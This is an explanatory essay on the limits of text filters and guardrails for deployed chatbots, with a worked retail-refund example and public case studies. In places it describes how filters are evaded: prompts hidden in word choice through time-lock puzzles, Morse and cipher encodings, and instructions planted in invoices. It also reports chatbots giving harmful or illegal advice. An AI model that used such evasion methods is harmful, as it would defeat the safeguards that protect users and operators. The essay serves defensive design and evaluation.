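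Two recent mathematical papers on rules for judging text stop short of proving that guardrails will always fail, although journalists have reported both as proof of this.

### Rules that judge what a text means

Word lists, like Geada's patterns, miss some harmful messages and block some innocent ones. A longer list catches more paraphrases but also blocks more innocent messages. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, considers the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A list that includes "break encryption" blocks all three, and the thief can ask again in other words.

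A trained classifier does better because it processes the whole message and can learn that a knife is harmless in a question about cutting up a chicken. But it learns from a limited set of examples, and attackers can write messages unlike any of them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts on two small classifiers. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers rewrote the prompts in simple codes such as Morse, the classifiers let through up to 88% and 92%. Both date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

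Even a better text classifier can't tell an honest customer from a liar when both write "My kettle arrived cracked". If a filter blocks 30% of messages with that wording, it blocks 30% of the honest customers and misses 70% of the liars. For identical messages, the miss rate and the false-block rate always add up to 100%.

### The theorem of Ball and colleagues

Ball, Goldwasser, Kreuter, Reingold and Rothblum prove a limit for a different case, in which the harmful request is hidden in the message. Their definitions are fairly close to how real products work. The model is any program that generates text token by token, as LLMs do. An input filter is a separate program that reads the prompt and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's developers can train it on any data and query the model as often as they like, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must also pass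 most innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. The innocent prompts come from a generator that imitates honest users and produces a wide variety of text.

The theorem applies only if the filter has much less computing time than the model. If the model needs about *t* steps per token, the filter must run in far fewer than *t* to the power ε, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and *t* were a million, the limit would be 1,000 steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing time would have 10,000 steps, which is too many for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, but that isn't enough for the theorem to apply. They give no value of ε for real systems, so a company can't check whether its filter is below the limit.

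The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that a sender can create quickly but that anyone else can open only after a long chain of calculations. Extra processors don't help, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996 and believe it is secure, but nobody has proved that it is.

Under this assumption, for any such generator of innocent prompts and any model M, there exist a generator of disguised harmful prompts and a modified model M′ such that:

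- M′ responds to a disguised request almost exactly as M would respond to the same request made openly;
- M′ behaves like M on nearly all innocent prompts;
- no filter below the limit can tell disguised prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing.

A filter this weak therefore can't block the disguised prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

In the proof, an attacker hides a request in a prompt's choice of words. A program that writes ordinary text makes many random choices between suitable words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a locked message that contains the request and looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. M′ works out which choices produced the prompt, takes the time to open the lock, and follows the request. The filter doesn't have time to open the lock, so it can't detect anything unusual.

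Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In that case, the harm in a reply is hidden from the filter and emerges only later, in the outside world. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harmful replies are easy to recognise. A reply containing a customer's card number is easy to recognise, so the theorem gives the retailer no reason to remove its card-number filter.

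#### Two versions of the paper

Ball, Gluch and colleagues released the first version in July 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Its title and claims were bolder than those of the later version. They argued that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and called filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals "in principle, impossible".

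The revised version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has a plainer title, and its abstract leaves out the claim about intelligence and judgment. The abstract now says that the input-filter result depends on a "computational asymmetry" between filter and model. The revised version also moves some results to an appendix. These results require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

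The revised paper still concludes that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. That goes further than the theorem, which concerns a specially built model, M′. Both versions concede that M′ is artificial. The 2025 text calls its behaviour "contrived", and Ball and colleagues call it "stylized" in one print of the 2026 paper. Any user can trigger M′ without a secret key, but someone must first have built it to respond to hidden messages.

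Greg Gluch, who co-authored the result, taught it at MIT in April 2026. According to the lecture notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), *Lecture 18*, the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to attack, because M′ is "a freshly-constructed wrapper around" the original. This is much narrower than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). The article suggests that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

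### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, Help Net Security ran an even stronger headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. It was based on Vassilev's article, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published on 14 May, according to NIST's record of the paper. NIST announced the article on 9 June and claimed that, whatever guardrails a developer builds, some prompt can defeat them.

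The proofs in the December 2025 text establish a different result. Vassilev adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

Suppose a reliable checker could verify, for some very large *n*, that no program shorter than *n* bits can print a particular blocked prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof for one of the prompts, and print that prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, and writing down a number as large as a billion takes only about 30 bits. For large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than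 *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify such a statement when *n* is that large.

The theorem therefore shows that no checker can verify every truth about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given blocked prompt. But a guardrail only has to decide whether to block *x*, which the proof defines as a prompt that the policy already blocks. The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocks every message is a counterexample, since it is a finite set of rules and no prompt gets past it.

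Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of messages. The number of possible messages is then finite, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for each one, though in practice it would be far too large to build.

The broader claim may still be true of any filter that lets customers get help. Vassilev argues less formally that language gives people almost unlimited ways to hide a harmful aim, which is a good reason to expect new attacks. Whether or not the proof supports it, he gives sensible advice that organisations should keep searching for such attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

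### From existence to practice

Even a sound proof that some prompt gets past a filter would not establish the filter's failure rate. It would apply equally to a filter that misses one attack in a billion and one that misses half. The retailer needs the failure rate to decide whether a filter is worth its cost. A filter that a cryptographer could get past would still save £3,150 a day if it stopped 90 of the 100 daily attacks and each would have led to a £35 refund.

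Few refund scammers know cryptography, and the retailer's model probably wasn't built to open locked messages. The theorem matters more to a company that downloads a model from an untrusted source. If someone has built that model to misbehave on a hidden signal, an input filter much weaker than the model may be unable to detect the signal.

Like M′, ordinary models can follow instructions that a small filter can't read. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a simple substitution cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The retailer can partly address this weakness by rejecting messages that look encoded, because hardly any honest customer writes in cipher. The prompts in the theorem are harder to stop because they look like ordinary text.

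The theorem also doesn't cover filters as capable as the model. The retailer could have a second copy of its main model check every message, which would add cost and delay. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that prompts designed for such a filter might still fool it, so the retailer would have to test it.

The results give a buyer good reason to distrust any supplier who guarantees that a text filter will stop every attack. If even one successful attack would be unacceptable, the retailer needs a control that doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

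### A trust boundary around the refund tool

When the model calls the refund function, it supplies an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, ordinary code can do the following:

1. Take the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation.
2. Look up the order, and stop if it belongs to someone else.
3. Stop if the amount exceeds the price paid minus any earlier refunds.
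4. Send the money only to the card that paid.

A scammer might trick the model into treating her as the store manager, but the refund code doesn't take her message as input. If she requests a £3,500 refund on a £35 kettle, the request fails whether she writes it in English, in Welsh or as a poem. She can get back at most £35, on the card she used, for a kettle she actually bought. The retailer can therefore calculate its largest possible loss from its order records, without estimating a miss rate.

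The same method works for data. If the order-lookup function returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the model can't reveal another customer's address from them, however cleverly someone asks. The testers who tried to stop leaks of personal data in 2023 similarly advised moving the data to where the assistant can't access it.

These guarantees hold only if the code is correct, every route to a payment passes through it, and the login is genuine, since a thief with a stolen password passes the identity check. If two refund requests arrive together, the code might also approve both because neither refund has gone out yet. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by recording an approved call before the tool runs, so that the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is still unknown.

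#### What coded checks cost

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written, though no proof can show that a company has chosen the right rules. They then tested five Qwen models on simulated retail, airline and telecoms tasks.

| | No checks | Checks | Checks, with the reason for each refusal |
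|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which an LLM judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the checks and none with them. The zero is true almost by definition, because the rules that blocked actions also defined which ones were forbidden. The judge's figures are more informative because the judge looked for breaches of the full written policy, including parts the coded rules didn't cover. But the judge was one of the five tested models and could make mistakes.

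Some parts of a policy are hard to code because the relevant fact appears only in the conversation. *TACT-Bench* (2026) notes this weakness in a set of coded retail checks. If a customer mentions that she dropped the kettle and then asks for a refund because it "arrived damaged", the order records don't show her admission. The retailer could add a text filter to look for such admissions, but like other text filters, it would miss some and block some legitimate requests.

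A very strict boundary can make an assistant almost useless. In another experiment, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns that developers may switch off the protection entirely if the rules are too narrow.

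Coded checks can also increase the number of tasks completed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks to an airline assistant whose booking tools would carry out any correctly formatted request. With a small model, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the checks stopped forbidden changes that would otherwise have spoiled the booking without an error message. Nearly all the gain came from one check, which blocked nothing wrongly in 161 uses. Another had a precision of only 5%, so a company should measure false blocks by coded rules too. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own conditions, the added checks made little difference.

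### Separating untrusted text from decisions

A cap and an identity check work well for refunds because the retailer's records show what each customer can claim. Other actions are harder to limit. If the retailer also had an assistant that reads and pays suppliers' invoices, a large payment to a new account might be legitimate, but an attacker could also write a false account number into an invoice.

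CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by dividing the work between two models. One model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any untrusted text. The other reads the invoices and returns values, such as an amount or a date, but can't call any tools. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary code also labels each value with its source, so a payment tool can reject an account number that came from an untrusted document. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check each tool call only when it happens. Enforcing a rule such as "refund only after checking the order" requires a record of earlier steps, which the rules of Sankar and colleagues can use.

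In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built a successor called Randori and compared it with CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, each run three times. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, no exceptions allowed | not tested | 54.2% |

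Turning on CaMeL's policy checks cut completed tasks by nearly half. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points either way, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another successor with the same problem. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 tasks in a workplace chat system with its policies off and 8 with them on.

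CaMeL's policy checks prevented few additional attacks in the banking test. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 did with them on. Most of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, so the checks might help more against an attacker who had studied the design. Code at a trust boundary can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found ways for secret information to slip past CaMeL's labels.

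Randori completes more tasks partly because its plan can include exceptions that allow particular untrusted values into sensitive actions. The model chooses these exceptions before it reads any outside data. Attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the assistant to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking all such exceptions stops this attack but also stops honest payments that depend on a document. Garby and colleagues regard these cases as the limit of defences that track where information comes from, because the only sign of fraud is in the document's contents.

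Trust boundaries also don't prevent harmful advice. If a customer asks whether she can keep using a kettle with a cracked base and the assistant says it is safe once dry, no tool runs and no coded limit applies. The retailer can reduce such errors with output filters and accuracy tests, but cannot rule them out. The stakes are higher for the health assistant. Code can keep it out of other patients' records, but its main job is to give advice, and a reply can include a dangerous dose without breaking any access rule.

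## Deciding whether to launch

The retailer's assistant and the health assistant will both make some mistakes after launch, however long their teams test them. Each organisation has to decide which mistakes would stop the launch and how many of the others it can accept.

### Setting pass marks before testing

IMDA advises developers to set each pass mark before they test, partly to prevent "moving goalposts" once they have seen the results. Without a pass mark already set, a manager who learns four days before launch that 7% of scams succeed will probably find a reason to accept that rate.

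Some failures call for a hard gate, meaning one confirmed case stops the release until the team has dealt with it. IMDA suggests hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as terrorist material or harmful replies about self-harm, and for limits set by a regulator. The retailer would add any reply that reveals a customer's address to someone else. Unlike a £35 refund, which the retailer can write off, that disclosure can't be undone, and it could let a violent ex-husband find the customer.

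An application is more likely to pass a hard gate if its team tests less. An assistant that leaks an address in one out of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of getting through 100 test conversations without a leak, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. The team should therefore set the number of test conversations when it sets the gate. A person should read any reply that an LLM judge flags before the flag stops the launch, because judges raise false alarms. IMDA cautions that a pass shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the test.

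For less serious failures, the retailer can compare the assistant with something else. Its pass marks might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Failure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | None in 3,000 conversations (hard gate) | Nobody can undo the harm |
| Gives dangerous advice about a product | None in 1,000 questions (hard gate) | Someone could get hurt |
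| Misstates the returns policy | At most 2% of answers | Staff get 3% wrong |
| Blocks an honest message | At most 1% | The help desk can handle about 1,000 extra contacts a day |
| Insults a customer who provokes it | No more often than the model alone | The application shouldn't make the model worse |

To compare the assistant with staff, the retailer can give both the same 500 old questions and have people grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Even if their average error rates are equal, the assistant may be riskier because it may repeat a mistake, such as misquoting the returns period, to everyone who asks, while a tired employee makes it with one customer. A scammer who finds a trick that works on the assistant can also use it all night. The retailer therefore has a good reason to require an error rate of 2% from the assistant when the staff's rate is 3%.

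Comparing the application with the model alone is useful because building an application can weaken the model's safety training. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which harmless extra training, an added document search and small changes to the model's instructions each had this effect. If the finished assistant insults people more often than the model alone, something the team added is probably the cause.

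Once a product exists, it is natural to compare each new version with the previous one. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) did this strictly for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026), the team chose six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reputational safety. Each change had to aim to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse.

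A rule that rejects a change if any criterion gets worse should allow for chance. Suppose a team counts a drop only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A change that has no effect on five criteria will still appear to harm at least one of them about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵, if the measurements are independent). The team should repeat the test before abandoning the change.

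A team can have good reasons to change a pass mark after testing. If the retailer adds a limit on refunds, each missed scam costs less, so it could reasonably accept more misses. If the failures turn out to be more serious than expected, it should make the mark stricter. IMDA accepts changes in either direction as long as the team has evidence for them and documents them. The record should include the old and new marks, the evidence, the date and the name of whoever approved the change, preferably someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date.

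### Litmus and the last 1%

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall pass mark with hard gates. IMDA reports that Litmus has 1,600 prompts covering security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, though agencies can change that figure. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* page still labels the service a proof of concept. Development teams can run it automatically whenever they prepare a new release.

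The default 95% pass mark allows 80 unsafe answers. The argument for tolerating them is that most people who use a government chatbot mean no harm, a few will try something clever, and no application can resist every creative attack. But if each category had 400 prompts, an application could give unsafe advice on a fifth of the specialised questions and still score 95%. Litmus therefore requires investigation and a remedy for even one high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

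Even with a higher pass mark, somebody would still have to read the failures, because the score doesn't measure how serious they are. Two health assistants could each fail 16 of the 1,600 prompts and score 99%. One's failures might all be mildly opinionated remarks about a minister, while the other's might all be replies telling people with chest pain to wait until morning. IMDA gives the same warning about a 99% score in general terms. Reading 16 replies takes less than an hour.

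The problem also occurs within single answers. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of Singapore Airlines' website assistant on 2,800 questions. One measure was the share of facts in the correct answer that appeared in the assistant's answer. At 95%, the missing facts could concern meal choices or the traveller's need for a visa. The measure counts these omissions equally, and Resaro suggests weighting facts by importance in future. For a launch decision, it recommends looking for patterns in the errors and asking whether their effect on users is acceptable.

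### Matching the response to the cause

Once the retailer knows why a result fell short, it can choose a response.

Configuration faults and framework defects require a repair and then a full retest. If a developer worded the fraud check backwards, for example, the wrong messages reached the main model and the output filter during testing, so the results for those parts mean little. IMDA also recommends rerunning the full test set after any change to the model's instructions, because fixing one kind of failure may cause another. These faults delay a launch but are seldom a reason to cancel it.

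If a filter lacks coverage, the retailer can add a detector or narrow what the assistant does. For example, if the fraud classifier works poorly in Welsh, the retailer could train it on Welsh messages, or launch only in English and pass Welsh speakers to staff. Narrowing the scope is usually faster, but the assistant then has to recognise requests it shouldn't handle, and that check can miss some too. Removing the documents or tools needed for an excluded job is safer than telling the model not to do it.

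When the task is beyond any text filter, another month of tuning will mostly waste money. The retailer has four main alternatives:

- **Remove the data.** An assistant that never receives addresses can't disclose them, but it also can't tell a customer where her parcel went.
- **Cap the action in code.** This limits the damage from each failure without reducing the number of failures.
- **Require human approval.** A member of staff checks each large refund before the money moves.
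- **Withhold the feature.** The assistant launches without the refund tool and gives customers a link to the ordinary refund form.

AI Verify Foundation reports that 12 of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot kept a person in the loop. But an employee who approves 400 refund requests a day may stop reading them, so the retailer should test the approval step as well. It could slip 20 fraudulent requests into the queue and count how many the employee approves.

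Code can't cap the harm from a wrong dose, so the health agency could have its assistant answer dose questions with text that a pharmacist has already approved, or decline them and give a phone number. If neither works well enough, the agency should leave dose questions out of the launch.

### What a refund cap does for the decision

Suppose the retailer's filter misses 50 fraudulent refund requests a day. If code refuses any automatic refund above £50, and each miss can lead to only one refund, the retailer loses at most

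50 misses × £50 = £2,500 a day.

Unless the code limits how much each scammer can get, the miss rate can't be used to calculate a maximum loss. Fifty misses would cost £1,750 if each scammer asked for £35, and £175,000 if each asked for £3,500. A test of the filter's accuracy can't show which is more likely, because it counts misses without measuring the amounts requested.

The £2,500 is a maximum rather than a forecast, and it holds only under two conditions. Code has to enforce the limit of one refund per miss, because the maximum would be ten times higher if each missed message could trigger ten refunds. The number of misses also has to stay near 50. If somebody posts a working trick online and 500 scams get through the next day, the maximum rises to £25,000.

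A daily limit on automatic refunds would protect the retailer even then. Suppose honest customers receive about 200 automatic refunds a day, worth £7,000 in total. The retailer could have code send every further request to staff once the day's automatic refunds reach £10,000. Its loss could then never exceed £10,000 a day, even if the filter stopped working completely. But scammers might use up the limit by noon, and honest customers would have to wait.

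The £50 cap also costs money. If another 40 honest customers a day claim more than £50, and each claim takes £2 of an employee's time, the retailer pays £80 a day for the extra checks, which looks cheap next to the losses the cap prevents. The retailer could still lose up to £2,500 a day, or more than £900,000 a year, and might well decide that it can't afford that. Lowering the cap to £20 would reduce the maximum loss to £1,000 a day but send more customers to staff. These figures don't cover leaked addresses, which need their own gate.

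### Four real decisions

#### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The researchers who designed and studied Tessa gave it only prewritten replies, because they thought AI wasn't ready for these patients. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature in 2022 that generated new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it and it would never have agreed.

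In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had previously had an eating disorder, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, for help. It suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots of the conversation, and set no date for its return.

The original study was no longer good evidence about Tessa, because Cass had since changed the product. Prewritten replies had not been a complete safeguard either. In October 2022, another specialist had complained that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said those words came from the prewritten script, but the original researchers denied writing them.

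#### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. When reporters tested it in 2024, it gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law, suggesting that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept it online and promised to fix it. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would accept.

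That did not change until the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It had stayed online for about 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

#### GOV.UK Chat

GDS expanded access to GOV.UK Chat in stages. In 2023 it held three internal rounds, in which civil servants tried to break the system, then tested the chatbot with a dozen users and invited 1,000 more. Most survey respondents found it useful. But GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) also reports that the chatbot's accuracy fell short of what a government site needs, and that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

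GDS kept working on GOV.UK Chat instead of launching it. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced the next pilot, which used links on selected business pages and a waiting list. About 10,000 people took part. The chatbot gave no answer to some ambiguous questions, so GDS had it ask clarifying questions. GDS then ran a four-week trial with 641 users of the government's phone app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

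GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots and says that its guardrails stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.6%. But GDS doesn't explain in that post how it identified the attempts. If it relied on the guardrails to detect them, the count would leave out any successful attack that the guardrails missed.

On 26 March 2026, GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the app without publicity. More than 7,800 people tried it in the following weeks, and it performed about as well as it had in the pilot. GDS officially launched it on 14 May, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as experimental.

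Careful staging did not prevent every serious error. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, tried the chatbot in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that, when asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise, although such a gift can lead to a large tax bill. LITRG's small sample suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%. This could be consistent with the average reported for all topics, since accuracy can be lower on some topics than on others.

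#### Anthropic's pause

Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause was still in force in early December 2026.

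Anthropic has separately delayed the training of its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it doesn't affect the models customers already use.

Anthropic is holding back new models so that its safety measures can keep up. The retailer is deciding about a finished application rather than a model, but it might similarly withhold the refund tool while it improved its fraud filter. A company can lose sales by waiting, though investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news, which is weak evidence because a share price can move for many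 reasons. If the retailer paused its launch until its filters improved, it would need to specify how much improvement it required so that it could tell when to end the pause.

### A strict gate or a limited release

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to leave MyCity online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. She objected that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight. The people at risk hadn't agreed to be part of an experiment, and many had never used the chatbot. A family could lose a home if a landlord believed its answer about vouchers, and waiters could lose money if a café owner believed what it said about taking a cut of their tips.

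MyCity also shows how hard it can be to withdraw a product after launch. A promise to improve it was enough to keep it online for almost two years, whereas a strict gate would have required the improvement before launch. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants a legal gate that would block the training or deployment of the most powerful models if safety and security had not kept pace with their abilities.

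The case for a limited release is that developers can't predict what the public will ask. GDS's staff knew what the chatbot could answer, and only when thousands of outsiders used it did GDS learn how often people ask ambiguous questions. Delay can also harm people. The government says its helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, and people who can't get through may miss a deadline or a payment. If the chatbot helps most of them, holding it back until it is nearly perfect could do more harm than its mistakes.

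However, a small release mostly reveals common problems. The 641 people in the app pilot asked 2,670 questions, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 questions would have had only a 23% chance of appearing. Users may also not notice a failure when it happens. Someone who gave her sister a house on the chatbot's advice might not realize the advice was bad until she got the tax bill.

Much of the disagreement is about who the mistakes harm. When the retailer's assistant refunds a scammer, the retailer loses the money and can learn from the loss. When the assistant reveals a customer's address, the retailer also learns something, but the customer may have to move house. A limited release is easy to justify when the risk is a bad refund and hard to justify when it is a leaked address. The retailer can treat these risks differently. It could require the assistant to pass every hard gate, then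 offer it to 500 customers for four weeks with the refund cap in place. It should tell them that the assistant is new, let them switch to a person at any time, and honour any wrong promise the assistant makes.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer

The retailer might have to honour those promises anyway. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after the journey.

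Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

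The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. A judge elsewhere might give more weight to a prominent disclaimer. Still, an operator would be unwise to plan on blaming the software or its supplier. If the retailer's assistant wrongly states a 60-day returns period, the retailer should expect to honor it for customers who relied on it.

Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department worked on MyCity, said that what happened in the Air Canada case "can't happen to government", as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

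Liability shifts only part of the risk to the operator, because a customer has to notice the error, prove what the chatbot said and think the claim worth the trouble. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and LITRG advises people who use GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots too. It also reminds them that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the tax rules, even if the government's chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

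### Retesting and monitoring

A test result applies to the version that the team tested. The table adapts IMDA's advice on retesting to the retailer's assistant.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version from the supplier | Everything, including any filter that uses the model |
| New instructions for the model | The full test set |
| New filter or cut-off | The filter alone, then attacks and honest requests through the whole application |
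| New tool, or higher limits on an old one | Everything, with new red teaming aimed at the tool |
| Complaints about a topic the tests didn't cover | The existing tests, plus new ones on that topic |
| No known change | A small part of the test set, on a regular schedule |

An application can change while it is being tested. The operator of Singapore's Changi Airport had its chatbot tested in 2025, and AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) lists platform upgrades during the pilot among the difficulties. Results from before and after an upgrade apply to two different products, so the team should freeze the version during testing or restart the tests after an upgrade.

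GOV.UK Chat will soon need extensive retesting. GDS's *GOV.UK app*, part of the government's digital roadmap, lists plans for March 2027 to have the chatbot work through questions in several steps and show each answer as it writes it. GDS has said that showing partial answers means redesigning some of its guardrails. After these changes, the old result of 508 blocked attempts will be weak evidence of how well the guardrails work.

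The retailer may also get no warning of a change, as NEDA says happened with Tessa. Its contracts should require suppliers to announce changes in advance. It can also send the assistant the same 50 test messages every morning. If an unannounced update makes the assistant fail on 5% of such messages, the first test after the update has about a 92% chance of catching at least one failure.

Customers' questions will change even if the software doesn't. After a product recall, for example, the retailer's assistant will face questions that no tester thought of. Resaro suggests collecting the live questions that differ most from the test set, writing correct answers to them and comparing these with the assistant's answers. GDS monitors live conversations automatically and has people review the ones that raise concerns. The retailer should also have staff read a random sample, because automatic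 monitoring can miss the same things as the filters, and customers complain only about errors they notice. Problems with refunds will show up most clearly in the payment ledger.

### When to withdraw the assistant

The retailer should write down its conditions for withdrawal before launch, for the same reason that it sets pass marks before testing. They might be:

- One confirmed leak of a customer's data switches off order lookups at once.
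- One confirmed piece of dangerous advice about a product stops the assistant from answering safety questions.
- If automatic refunds reach the £10,000 limit twice in a week, the refund tool stays off until the team has found the cause.
- If the assistant blocks more than 2% of honest messages for two days running, the retailer goes back to the previous version.

Each shutdown condition disables as little of the assistant as possible, which makes people more willing to act on it. A manager who can only shut down the whole assistant may hesitate for a day while it leaks addresses. Someone on every shift needs the authority to act without calling a meeting, and the team should practise the shutdown before launch to check that the switch works.

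Customers also need another way to get help if the assistant is taken offline. When NEDA took Tessa offline, it was already closing the telephone helpline that had served people for more than 20 years. The retailer should keep enough staff to answer urgent messages without the assistant, at least for the first few months.

Before switching a feature back on, the team should know why it failed, fix the cause and pass the full test again, including new cases based on the failure. NEDA first complained about Tessa seven months before the withdrawal. Cass quickly removed the offending words about snacks and dealt with a later complaint about a generated answer "right away", but Tessa was still giving diet advice in May.
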